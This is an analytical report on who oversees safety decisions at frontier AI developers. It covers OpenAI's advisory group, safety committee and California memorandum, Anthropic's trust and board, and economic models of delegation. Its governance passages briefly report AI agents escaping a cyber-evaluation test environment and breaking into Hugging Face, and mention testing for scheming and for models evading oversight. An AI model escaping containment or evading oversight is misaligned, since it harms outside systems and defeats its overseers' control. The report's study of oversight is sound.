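# Who should oversee safety at frontier AI developers: safety staff, boards or outside bodies?

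## What do specialist, generalist and external oversight mean?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies repeatedly have to judge whether a model is safe enough to go ahead with. Safety oversight means checking those judgements and, where the overseer has the power, overruling them. The possible overseers are the company's own safety researchers, its board, and outside organisations such as auditors, testing groups and regulators.

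Suppose a company has finished training a model and told customers when to expect it. One group of testers reports that the model gave real help with a hard step in making a biological weapon. Another group thinks the test was poor because a patient student could have found the same help in textbooks. They add that the filters around the model would block most such requests anyway. A better test would take six weeks, and the launch is in ten days. Someone has to decide on that evidence whether to launch on schedule or postpone.

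### The people around the decision

The chief executive runs the company's operations and makes the decision unless a rule assigns it to someone else. The board of directors sets priorities, oversees risk and can dismiss the chief executive, but leaves management to run the company. Directors who hold no management job (non-executives) work for the company only part-time. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett (2023) argues that a board's main weakness stems from this, because part-time directors rely on what executives tell them, and executives may tell them what they want to hear.

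Safety staff are the employees who assess and reduce the risks of the company's models. They test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and they design safeguards to prevent such misuse. Unless the company arranges otherwise, they report to management, so the person they tell about a problem may also have set the launch date.

An outside evaluator is an organisation that gets access to a model, runs its own tests and reports the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) mentions three whose work developers have used. METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research tests for scheming and deception, and Irregular measures skill at cyberattacks. An evaluator's report may strongly influence whether a developer launches a model, but it doesn't give the evaluator the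 right to decide.

### What the overseer knows, and on whom the overseer depends

Overseers can differ in their knowledge and in their dependence on the company. A specialist is chosen for technical knowledge of AI risk, and a generalist for broad judgement or for experience in business, law or public life. Internal and external overseers differ in dependence, which is a matter of who pays them, who controls their access to the evidence and who can end their appointment. Arguments about oversight tend to confuse these two differences because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

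All four combinations exist. A member of the safety staff who tests models for biological risk is a specialist inside the company, and METR is a specialist outside it. The company's head of legal affairs is a generalist inside, and a judge is a generalist outside. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a dispute over that reached a court, a judge with no training in machine learning might have to resolve it.

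Overseers depend on the company they oversee to different degrees. Schuett treats METR as an external auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned it to evaluate their models, though he notes that METR regards itself as a research organisation. He also cites a definition based on whether the auditor has a contract with the company, which would make METR an *internal* auditor. Non-executive directors are also hard to classify, because they belong to the company's governing body but aren't the chief executive's subordinates. Even a regulator that takes no money from the company may depend on it for information.

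Overseers also differ in how much they know, and how much they need to know depends on what they are checking. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. Auditing the model itself means checking whether the tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they should, which requires scarce AI safety specialists. Auditing the surrounding systems includes checking whether the company would notice an intruder copying the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work. Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of this. Auditing governance means checking whether bad news reaches the board and whether anyone can override a release rule, and established corporate auditing methods are largely enough for that. In the example, resolving the dispute over the biology test requires a specialist, but finding out whether the chief executive ever saw the unfavourable report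 does not.

### Four powers

Overseers also differ in what they are able to do about a decision they dislike.

- **To advise** is to give an opinion that the decision-maker is free to ignore.
- **To veto** is to stop a decision without the power to take a different one. The holder of a veto can block the launch but can't order the company to build a safer model or spend more on testing.
- **To appoint and remove** is to choose the people who decide. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove a majority of its directors. That power alone gives the trustees no vote on any particular model.
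- **To audit** is to check whether the company's controls work and its claims are true, and to report the result to someone who can act on it. Without access to the evidence, an auditor has little to report.

An overseer may hold several of these powers at once. A board that can dismiss the chief executive can also give advice, and may have a veto over launches. The chief executive has more reason to follow the board's advice than advice from someone who lacks the power of dismissal.

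The form of a veto determines what happens when the safety chief doesn't respond. If a launch needs the chief's signature, it can't go ahead until the chief signs. A right to object lets the launch go ahead by default, so it is no use if the chief is on holiday or too badly informed to object.

Developers' published rules are often vague on these points. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Even for steps as serious as pausing development, most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and the researchers could not tell from the texts who had the final decision or a veto. The study graded only documents, so a company with a vague framework could still have clear procedures in practice, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.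 But outsiders have little else to rely on when judging whether a company kept its word.

### Training, internal use and release

A developer makes at least three decisions about a model, so an overseer with a veto needs to know which of them the veto covers. The company decides to train the model, which creates its capabilities. It decides to use the model internally, for example to write code or run experiments. And it decides to release the model, either as a service that it can later restrict or withdraw, or by publishing the weights, which it can't take back.

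Before a model is released, thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and, if it acts with some autonomy, it can do damage from inside the company's own network. Gomez and colleagues list all of these risks, and they judged in December 2025 that external assurance largely did not cover the risks of internal use before release. These risks also require different safeguards from those of public use, since a filter that refuses dangerous requests from the public does not stop someone from copying the weights. SB 53 partly addresses the gap by requiring the published frameworks to cover internal use.

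A committee that can only block public launches has no power over a model that the company keeps for itself. Its veto also comes late. By then the company has paid for the training run, its engineers may rely on the model, and its sales staff have promised a release date. With power over training, the committee could act before those pressures arise, but it would have to decide before anyone could test the finished model. Schuett points out that specific capabilities, some of them dangerous, can appear abruptly as models grow, which makes it hard to justify an early refusal with evidence or to trust an early approval.

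### The three lines model

Other industries have a standard scheme for dividing up this kind of work. In a bank, traders take risks to make money, a risk department monitors how much they could lose and challenges them when it looks like too much, and internal auditors check whether the risk department's controls work. Corporate risk managers call this the three lines model, or in older texts the "three lines of defense". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, maintains the best-known version. The latest revision, published on July 8, 2026 and written mainly for boards, is in the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

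Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company could adopt the scheme. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guidance document for developers, briefly sets out a similar division of responsibilities. The two right-hand columns below are taken from it.

| Line | Task | Who might do it at an AI developer | Reports to |
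|---|---|---|---|
| First | Runs the work and manages the risks that come with it | Research teams, under the head of research | Chief executive |
| Second | Supplies expertise on risk, monitors the work and challenges it | Risk management, under a chief risk officer; possibly legal, security and technical safety teams | Board, or its risk committee |
| Third | Checks independently whether the controls work | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive; possibly an ethics board | Board, or its audit committee |

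Internal audit is a permanent team, independent of management, that reports to the board. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief auditor advises it on how reliable that assessment is. For example, the risk officer might report that a model falls below the company's danger threshold for biology, and the auditor might add that the test was too easy to pass or that the team that built the model had graded it.

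The *Profile* suggests that a technical safety team can sit with risk management. Schuett was warier in 2022, writing that companies should "arguably avoid" giving such teams second-line duties, since in practice they rarely thought of themselves as responsible for managing risk. That observation is now dated, because a year later OpenAI published a safety framework and had a team whose whole task was catastrophic risk. His advice on lawyers may be more useful here. He argues that lawyers responsible for making the company comply with the law belong with those who run the work, and that lawyers who only advise and have no power of decision belong with the risk staff. The same test can be applied to safety staff. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is helping to build the product, while a colleague who measures whether the refusals hold up, and reports that they don't,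 is monitoring it, so one person who did both would be evaluating their own work.

Changing whom safety staff report to can make them only partly independent of management. In its 2020 position paper on the model, the IIA held that risk staff are "never fully independent from management", even when they report straight to the board, because their support and challenge form part of how management takes decisions. Internal auditors keep their independence by staying out of those decisions, and they are supposed to decline to audit anything they have recently been responsible for. Giving safety staff more power can therefore make them less independent. If they can veto releases, they become part of the release decision, and someone else has to audit how they use the veto.

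The scheme is popular but not well tested. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also reports critics' complaints that risk staff often lack the skill to challenge the people they monitor, and may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. Both complaints fit AI companies closely. The risk-management writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the 2026 wording has made the second line so broad that half the company could belong to it, and asks which board or management decisions the model would change.

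Frontier developers don't yet use internal audit enough for that objection to affect them much. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for the involvement of internal audit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now pushes companies towards it by requiring those that sign to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's handling of systemic risk is adequate, though they can choose who.

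Marks's complaint does show that the model leaves open who should have the final say on the launch in ten days' time. The answer depends on facts that vary by company and type of overseer: who knows enough to tell whether the biology test was sound, who can act on that knowledge while it can still help, and who answers for the mistake if a dangerous model is released or a harmless one is held back.

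## Who decides whether a model is trained or released at each developer?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can stop the release. Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing explains who chooses the directors but is unclear about who decides on a release. Even OpenAI's rules don't settle many questions about training a model or using it inside the company.

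### How a release moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase existing risks of such harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold would create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. It needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

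In the earlier example, testers disagree about a biology test ten days before a model's launch. OpenAI would first run automated tests on that model as proxies for the dangerous capability, then send the results in a Capabilities Report to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. The group considers how good the test was as well as the score, so the score alone doesn't determine its decision.

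The testers' dispute would come up here. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. If a patient student could have found the same help in textbooks, the model may not have crossed the threshold. A deep dive, which takes six weeks, would be the better test.

If the SAG thinks the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report is also required. The report lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The filters that block most dangerous requests would count as safeguards. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

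All of this is advice. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision on whether to launch and how much of the remaining risk to accept. It can also decide without the SAG taking part. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", so the chief executive in the example wouldn't have to wait six weeks for the better test.

The chief executive also has a lot of influence over the advice. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI says the short terms bring in fresh perspectives while reappointments preserve experience. Short terms also give members who want to be reappointed a reason not to challenge Leadership. As with launches, the SAG recommends changes to the framework and Leadership decides, so Leadership can rewrite the rules it applies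 unless the board objects.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework has no separate procedure for that judgement, so the chief executive presumably makes it too.

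Employees and outside evaluators can provide some check on how the chief executive uses this power. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. They could therefore find out if the chief executive had overridden the SAG. Outside evaluators are a weaker check, because OpenAI commits to using them only when it thinks a model warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available.

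The board is the last step in the process. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can look into the process, review decisions and demand reports from management, but the framework gives the full board the power to reverse a decision. On that text alone, the SSC has no veto of its own, and a launch goes ahead unless the board intervenes.

### What the California memorandum changed

The SSC's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate in the state and could have objected to the restructuring. He agreed not to object in return for OpenAI signing a memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General, 2025).

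Under the memorandum, the SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds for release. Suppose the SAG accepted the textbook argument and concluded that the model was below High. The framework would require no further safeguards, but the SSC could still hold the model back because it found the test unconvincing.

The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be stronger than a power to halt, because a launch that needs approval can't go ahead if the SSC does nothing. The memorandum contains both powers but doesn't explain how they would work together for an ordinary release.

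The answer may be in the contract, but OpenAI hasn't published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI also hasn't explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. There is some evidence that models go to the committee before release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data before "final review" had caused delays on other occasions.

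OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May 2024 as a committee that would make recommendations to the full board. Its original members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders, so the committee was reviewing the work of some of its own members. That September, the nonprofit's board set out the committee's present authority in a written resolution, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release.

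The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must now be a director of the OpenAI Foundation and may not sit on the company's board. The California Attorney General secured the chair's right to observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and to receive the information the company's directors get. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government job, he must stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

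The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its mission against those interests. The rule gives directors a good legal defense if an investor complains that they delayed a profitable model. It may be harder to follow in practice, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and have to consider its finances in their other decisions.

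Both states tried to reduce that overlap. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year of the restructuring the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only one. Christiano's appointment later that month appears to satisfy Delaware's condition. California's slightly different wording requires at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, that could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not.

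The memorandum is much harder for management to change than the framework. It ends only if both parties agree in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint the company's directors. For material changes to the SSC's authority, it owes him only advance notice, and the memorandum doesn't explicitly require his consent. He could still argue that removing the SSC's power to halt releases would breach the memorandum, in which OpenAI stated that the SSC "will continue to have" that power.

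According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework to match as of September 2026. The framework still described a single OpenAI board and didn't mention the SSC's power to halt a release. The memorandum is the better guide to what the SSC can do, because it is newer and OpenAI can't withdraw from it alone.

### Training and internal use at OpenAI

The memorandum is less helpful on decisions before release. The SSC oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models, but the California Attorney General had OpenAI spell out a power to stop releases and no power to stop earlier work. The approval right may extend to the start of a training run, depending on the terms of the unpublished contract.

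OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some internal use. It applies to a significant AI agent that only employees will use, if the agent is substantially more capable than what came before. It also applies during training if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework has no specific rule for who orders that halt, so under its general rule the final decision would fall to the chief executive or a delegate.

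In July 2026, a serious incident occurred without any release. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, a large group of AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The important decisions beforehand were about whether to continue testing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. A committee that reviewed only releases would not have reviewed either decision. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about them.

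In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. The post presents both as company decisions and doesn't identify who made them.

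It does contain a fairly precise rule for emergencies. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, and they don't have to reach the chief executive first. This rule applies only to work already under way, so the company still needs a rule for deciding whether to start it.

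The existing framework had no worked-out safeguards for the most dangerous models. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. By then the company had restarted its largest training run.

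Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained. OpenAI could answer that it had described new safeguards in August, and that the rule on halting development doesn't say where it must publish them. That may be a fair reading. But writing down safeguards in advance is meant to stop a company from deciding what is sufficient when it already has a valuable model it wants to keep developing, and OpenAI lost that protection here.

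In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument backed by evidence about the risks of going ahead, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was working on a framework to make this a regular practice.

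OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes one safety review between research and internal deployment, and another between internal and external deployment. The first would come before employees start using a model for practical work, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that such early checks are needed. But according to the post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, so a model could move from research into internal use without the SAG having reviewed it.

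OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May to explain how its practices meet California's SB 53 and the European code of practice, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document mainly applies to released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they evade oversight.

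The legal document names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible in the European Union. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. The document states that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved", but it doesn't name the person who decides on a release. An appendix to the Preparedness Framework gives that decision to the chief executive.

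This could matter if OpenAI broke its own decision rules, because SB 53's fines apply to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. If the company launched a model without following the appendix, the state could argue that the appendix counts because the framework refers to it, while OpenAI could argue that a reference to "additional detail" creates no obligation.

### Anthropic's trust, directors and founders

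Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, describes who could choose Anthropic's directors on the day the company's shares began trading in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), designed to have five trustees, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they can choose those three directors if they vote together.

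The founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes, but those votes can't elect a majority of the board. Outside investors can't elect even one director against the founders' wishes, even if they are unhappy about a delayed model. The trustees don't sit on the board themselves and depend on the four directors they appoint to act as they hope.

None of this establishes who decides whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus did not make clear who has the final say over a powerful but possibly dangerous one. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board. A prospectus is written for investors, so Anthropic could have an internal rule that isn't in it.

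If Anthropic faced the launch in the example, the trustees could stop it only indirectly, by persuading the four directors they had appointed or by replacing them. Those four could then outvote the other three and order management to wait, or dismiss the chief executive. Over months, that is a powerful threat, and a chief executive who expects to need the board's support will take it into account. With ten days left, the trustees could stop the launch only if they already knew about the disputed test and the directors were ready to act.

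OpenAI's structure offers a shorter route because the SSC can halt the model without replacing anyone. Its directors also have a clearer instruction about what to value, since they must leave shareholders' financial interests out of safety decisions. Anthropic's directors have no such rule. They may decide that safety should come first, but they have the usual duty in a public benefit corporation to balance the interests of shareholders, the people the company's activities affect, and its public mission.

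| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises on a release? | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive or a delegate appoints | Unclear from the prospectus |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | Unclear from the prospectus |
| Who can veto? | The SSC can halt a release; under the Preparedness Framework, the board can reverse any decision | No specific veto identified; the board has its general power over management |
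| Who appoints the people with that power? | The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, which also appoints the company's directors | The LTBT appoints four directors; shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of their votes |
| Does the rule cover training? | Yes for Critical models and some others; the SSC's explicit power to halt covers only releases | Unclear from the prospectus |
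| Does it cover internal use? | Yes for significant new agents; since 2026 a safety review also precedes internal deployment | Unclear from the prospectus |

### How raters score the written rules

Stelling and colleagues found in a December 2025 study that most frameworks are vague about who decides. They also scored the companies, recording the passage and reasoning behind each score, then combined the weighted scores into percentages. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

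The median score for governance, which includes decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight, was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the sample on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance. The 55-point gap between the median and best practice in governance was the widest in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies can copy governance from older industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk have yet to be invented. If so, developers don't need to wait for the science to mature before writing down who has a veto.

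One criterion in the study was whether the company has an executive dedicated to managing risk. The median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it documents such a position, the responsible scaling officer, in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were also assessed, but none received credit for a comparable post. They may still have clear rules on who decides, since a company can give the decision to a council or a group of executives instead.

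OpenAI's case shows why these scores should be interpreted with care. Its Preparedness Framework explicitly gives the chief executive the final decision, so the general complaint that nobody can tell who decides doesn't apply to OpenAI. But the framework omits the company's strongest check on the chief executive, the SSC's power to halt a release, so a rating based on frameworks would miss it. Outsiders could reasonably reply that a company should put its most important safety rule in its main safety document.

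The scoring has other limits. The researchers measured whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scores involve subjective judgement. Their criteria came from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the ratings, so a company that prefers another way of organising oversight could complain that the raters marked it against their own design. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas that include company practices outside the frameworks, but it examines the frameworks in less detail.

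Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clear justification. Several measured their risks relative to competitors, as OpenAI does when it reserves the right to adjust its safeguards. If each company relaxes its rules because another has done so, standards could fall across the industry even though every company follows its framework. To prevent this, a board would need authority over changes to the rules as well as individual launches.

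## When should a board defer to people who know more than it does?

A committee with the power to halt a release still has to decide when to use that power. Its members know less about the model than the people who tested it. They can follow the testers' recommendation, decide for themselves with little information, or pay for a second opinion. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, using small mathematical models with two parties, a principal and an agent. The principal has the right to decide, and the agent knows more but wants something slightly different. Here the principal is the board, and the agent is the safety staff or sometimes management.

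### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, an agent investigates several possible projects and proposes one, and the principal can investigate too. The principal picks the project she prefers if she learns enough, but if she learns nothing she approves whatever the agent proposes, because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly.

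Suppose the board learns enough to judge for itself 20% of the time, and the staff learn enough 80% of the time. The board then makes the real decision in 20% of cases. In another 64% (80% of the remaining 80%), only the staff know enough, and the board accepts their proposal. In the last 16%, nobody knows enough to propose anything. The board has formal authority in every case, but the staff have real authority about three times as often as the board does.

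How often the board learns enough depends partly on its workload and deadlines. A board with too many decisions, or too little time for each, investigates less and approves more. Directors who first hear of the disputed biology test ten days before the launch will probably accept whatever summary comes with it. Someone who expects the board to dislike a proposal may have a reason to submit it late. Aghion and Tirole raise this possibility but don't model it, and they add that a late proposal could also arouse suspicion.

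An uninformed board can still have power. The principal in the model approves everything because she would rather see any serious proposal go ahead than none. A board that thinks some launches could be disastrous can refuse every launch until the staff produce evidence that rules out disaster. This works only if directors can verify the evidence. They can confirm that a test took place, but if they can't tell a good biology test from a poor one, they still have to rely on the staff's word.

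Holding formal authority can also reduce the information a board receives. Subordinates whose aims differ sharply from their superior's may withhold material that would help her investigate, since a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule them. When their aims are close, keeping authority at the top can encourage communication. A board with a veto therefore needs a right to information that doesn't depend on management's goodwill, like the one California secured for the chair of OpenAI's safety committee.

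### How much bias a board can accept

A standard classroom example from Duke University's teaching slides (2025) can model a launch decision. The right level of caution lies somewhere between 0 (release now with ordinary safeguards) and 1 (the longest delay and the strictest safeguards). The board thinks every level is equally likely to be right. The staff know the right level exactly, but prefer one that is higher or lower by a fixed amount b, their bias. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1.

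A board that decides without knowing the right level should choose 0.5. Its average loss is then the variance of the uniform distribution, 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates, the staff miss the right level by b every time, so the loss is b². Delegation is better when b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.29. If the staff always want 0.2 too much caution, the board's loss from delegating is 0.04, less than half its loss from guessing.

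That limit is generous because it assumes the staff know the answer. If their knowledge removed only half the board's uncertainty, delegation would lose about 0.042 even without bias, and the largest acceptable bias would fall to about 0.20. The board also can't assume that its advisers are the best available. *Advice and Competence* (2025), which models leaders and officials, finds that a leader sometimes prefers advisers of limited competence because she must trade off how often she gets advice against how informative it is.

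### Advice or delegation

If the board asks the staff what they know and then decides for itself, the staff may exaggerate, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose the staff want 0.1 more caution than the board does. If the board believes their exact figures, the staff will report a level 0.1 too high. If the board starts subtracting 0.1, the staff have a reason to exaggerate further. The board therefore can't rely on exact figures, and the staff can credibly communicate only a rough range.

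With a bias of 0.1, the most informative advice has two versions, "low" and "high". The staff say "low" when the right level is below 0.3, and the board chooses the middle of that range, 0.15. They say "high" when it is above 0.3, and the board chooses 0.65. When the right level is exactly 0.3, the staff want 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so they gain nothing by misreporting. In general, the dividing line for a bias of b is 0.5 − 2b. At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches zero, so the staff always say "high" and the board learns nothing from the advice.

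When the bias b is below 0.25, advice is better than guessing but worse than delegation. If the staff have two messages, the board's average loss is b² + 1/48. It would lose b² under delegation too, and the extra 1/48 comes from the coarseness of the advice. A smaller bias allows more than two messages, but delegation still does better. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found similarly, for a wider range of cases, that the principal should prefer delegation as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Liang found an exception when advice has to pass through an intermediary, as it does when a chief executive relays the safety staff's views to the board.

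The board can improve on full delegation by setting a limit. If staff lean towards caution by 0.1, the board lets them choose any level up to 0.9. They hit the cap only when the right level is above 0.8, and in those cases the right level averages 0.9. If staff lean towards release, the board sets a minimum instead. A safety framework can set this minimum by stating the least the company must do and letting staff demand more. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, found that a threshold of this kind is best when biases are small and a long-lived principal deals with one agent after another.

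The table gives the board's average loss under each arrangement. The last column uses the best possible limit for each bias.

| Bias (b) | Decide blind | Take advice | Delegate fully | Delegate within a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The case for a veto is less clear. According to Dessein, keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One reason is that an agent who expects a veto will shape proposals to get past it, so the proposals reveal less of what the agent knows. But a veto can also deter an agent from proposing poor projects. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites a 2007 model by Marino in which this deterrence makes a veto worth having even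 when the conflict of interest is small.

Their own model is closer to a launch decision, because the principal can only accept or reject a project and the agent leans towards accepting. If the principal has no information of her own and this bias is small, following the agent's recommendation gives the same result as handing over the decision. If the bias is large and she would otherwise reject the project, she should keep the decision and ignore the advice. A principal with some information should keep the decision even when the bias is small, because she can act on her own evidence when it is strong and follow the agent when it isn't.

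Together, these results suggest that a board should let staff settle questions of degree, such as how strict a safeguard has to be, and keep the yes-or-no decision on release. Keeping that decision may change little in practice. Deimen and Szalay describe a case in which the informed party gets its way whoever has formal authority. The informed party honestly reports its conclusions, but not the observations behind them, and the other party accepts those conclusions without question.

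### Paying for an independent check

Now suppose the board can commission an independent check that reveals the right level of caution. The check involves a loss of c, which covers the fee and any delay and is on the same scale as the losses above. After the check the board makes no error, so it loses only c. If the alternative is full delegation, the board should commission the check when c is below b². That threshold is 0.01 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.04 for a bias of 0.2. Once the bias passes 0.29, the board would rather guess than delegate, and the threshold stays at 0.083. A board that can delegate within a limit has a better alternative, so its threshold is somewhat lower.

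Few real checks settle the matter completely. If a check gives a clear answer with probability q, and the board otherwise defers to the staff, the check is worth running only when c is below q × b². The six-week biology test might have an even chance of resolving the testers' dispute, which would make the highest c the board should accept half what it would be for a test certain to resolve it.

A board also rarely knows whether its staff are too cautious or too lax. They may be too cautious because people will blame them for a dangerous release, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost if they hold back a safe one. They may be too lax because they don't want to spoil the work of colleagues they like, or because they own equity in the company. The same person can feel all of these pressures.

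Delegating to staff who are equally likely to lean 0.3 towards caution or 0.3 towards release loses 0.09, which is worse than guessing, even though their average bias is zero. Uncertainty about bias therefore makes a check more valuable. It can also make advice better than delegation, a finding that Garfagnini and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Ottaviani.

Another drawback of checking is that staff who expect the board to redo their work have less reason to do it well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the more often the principal learns enough to decide for herself, the less effort the agent puts into investigating. They contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer monitoring improves behaviour. The same distinction probably applies to safety work. Checking whether staff ran the tests they promised should make them more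 careful, but they could become less careful if the board routinely substitutes its own judgement about what the results mean.

### What a second veto adds

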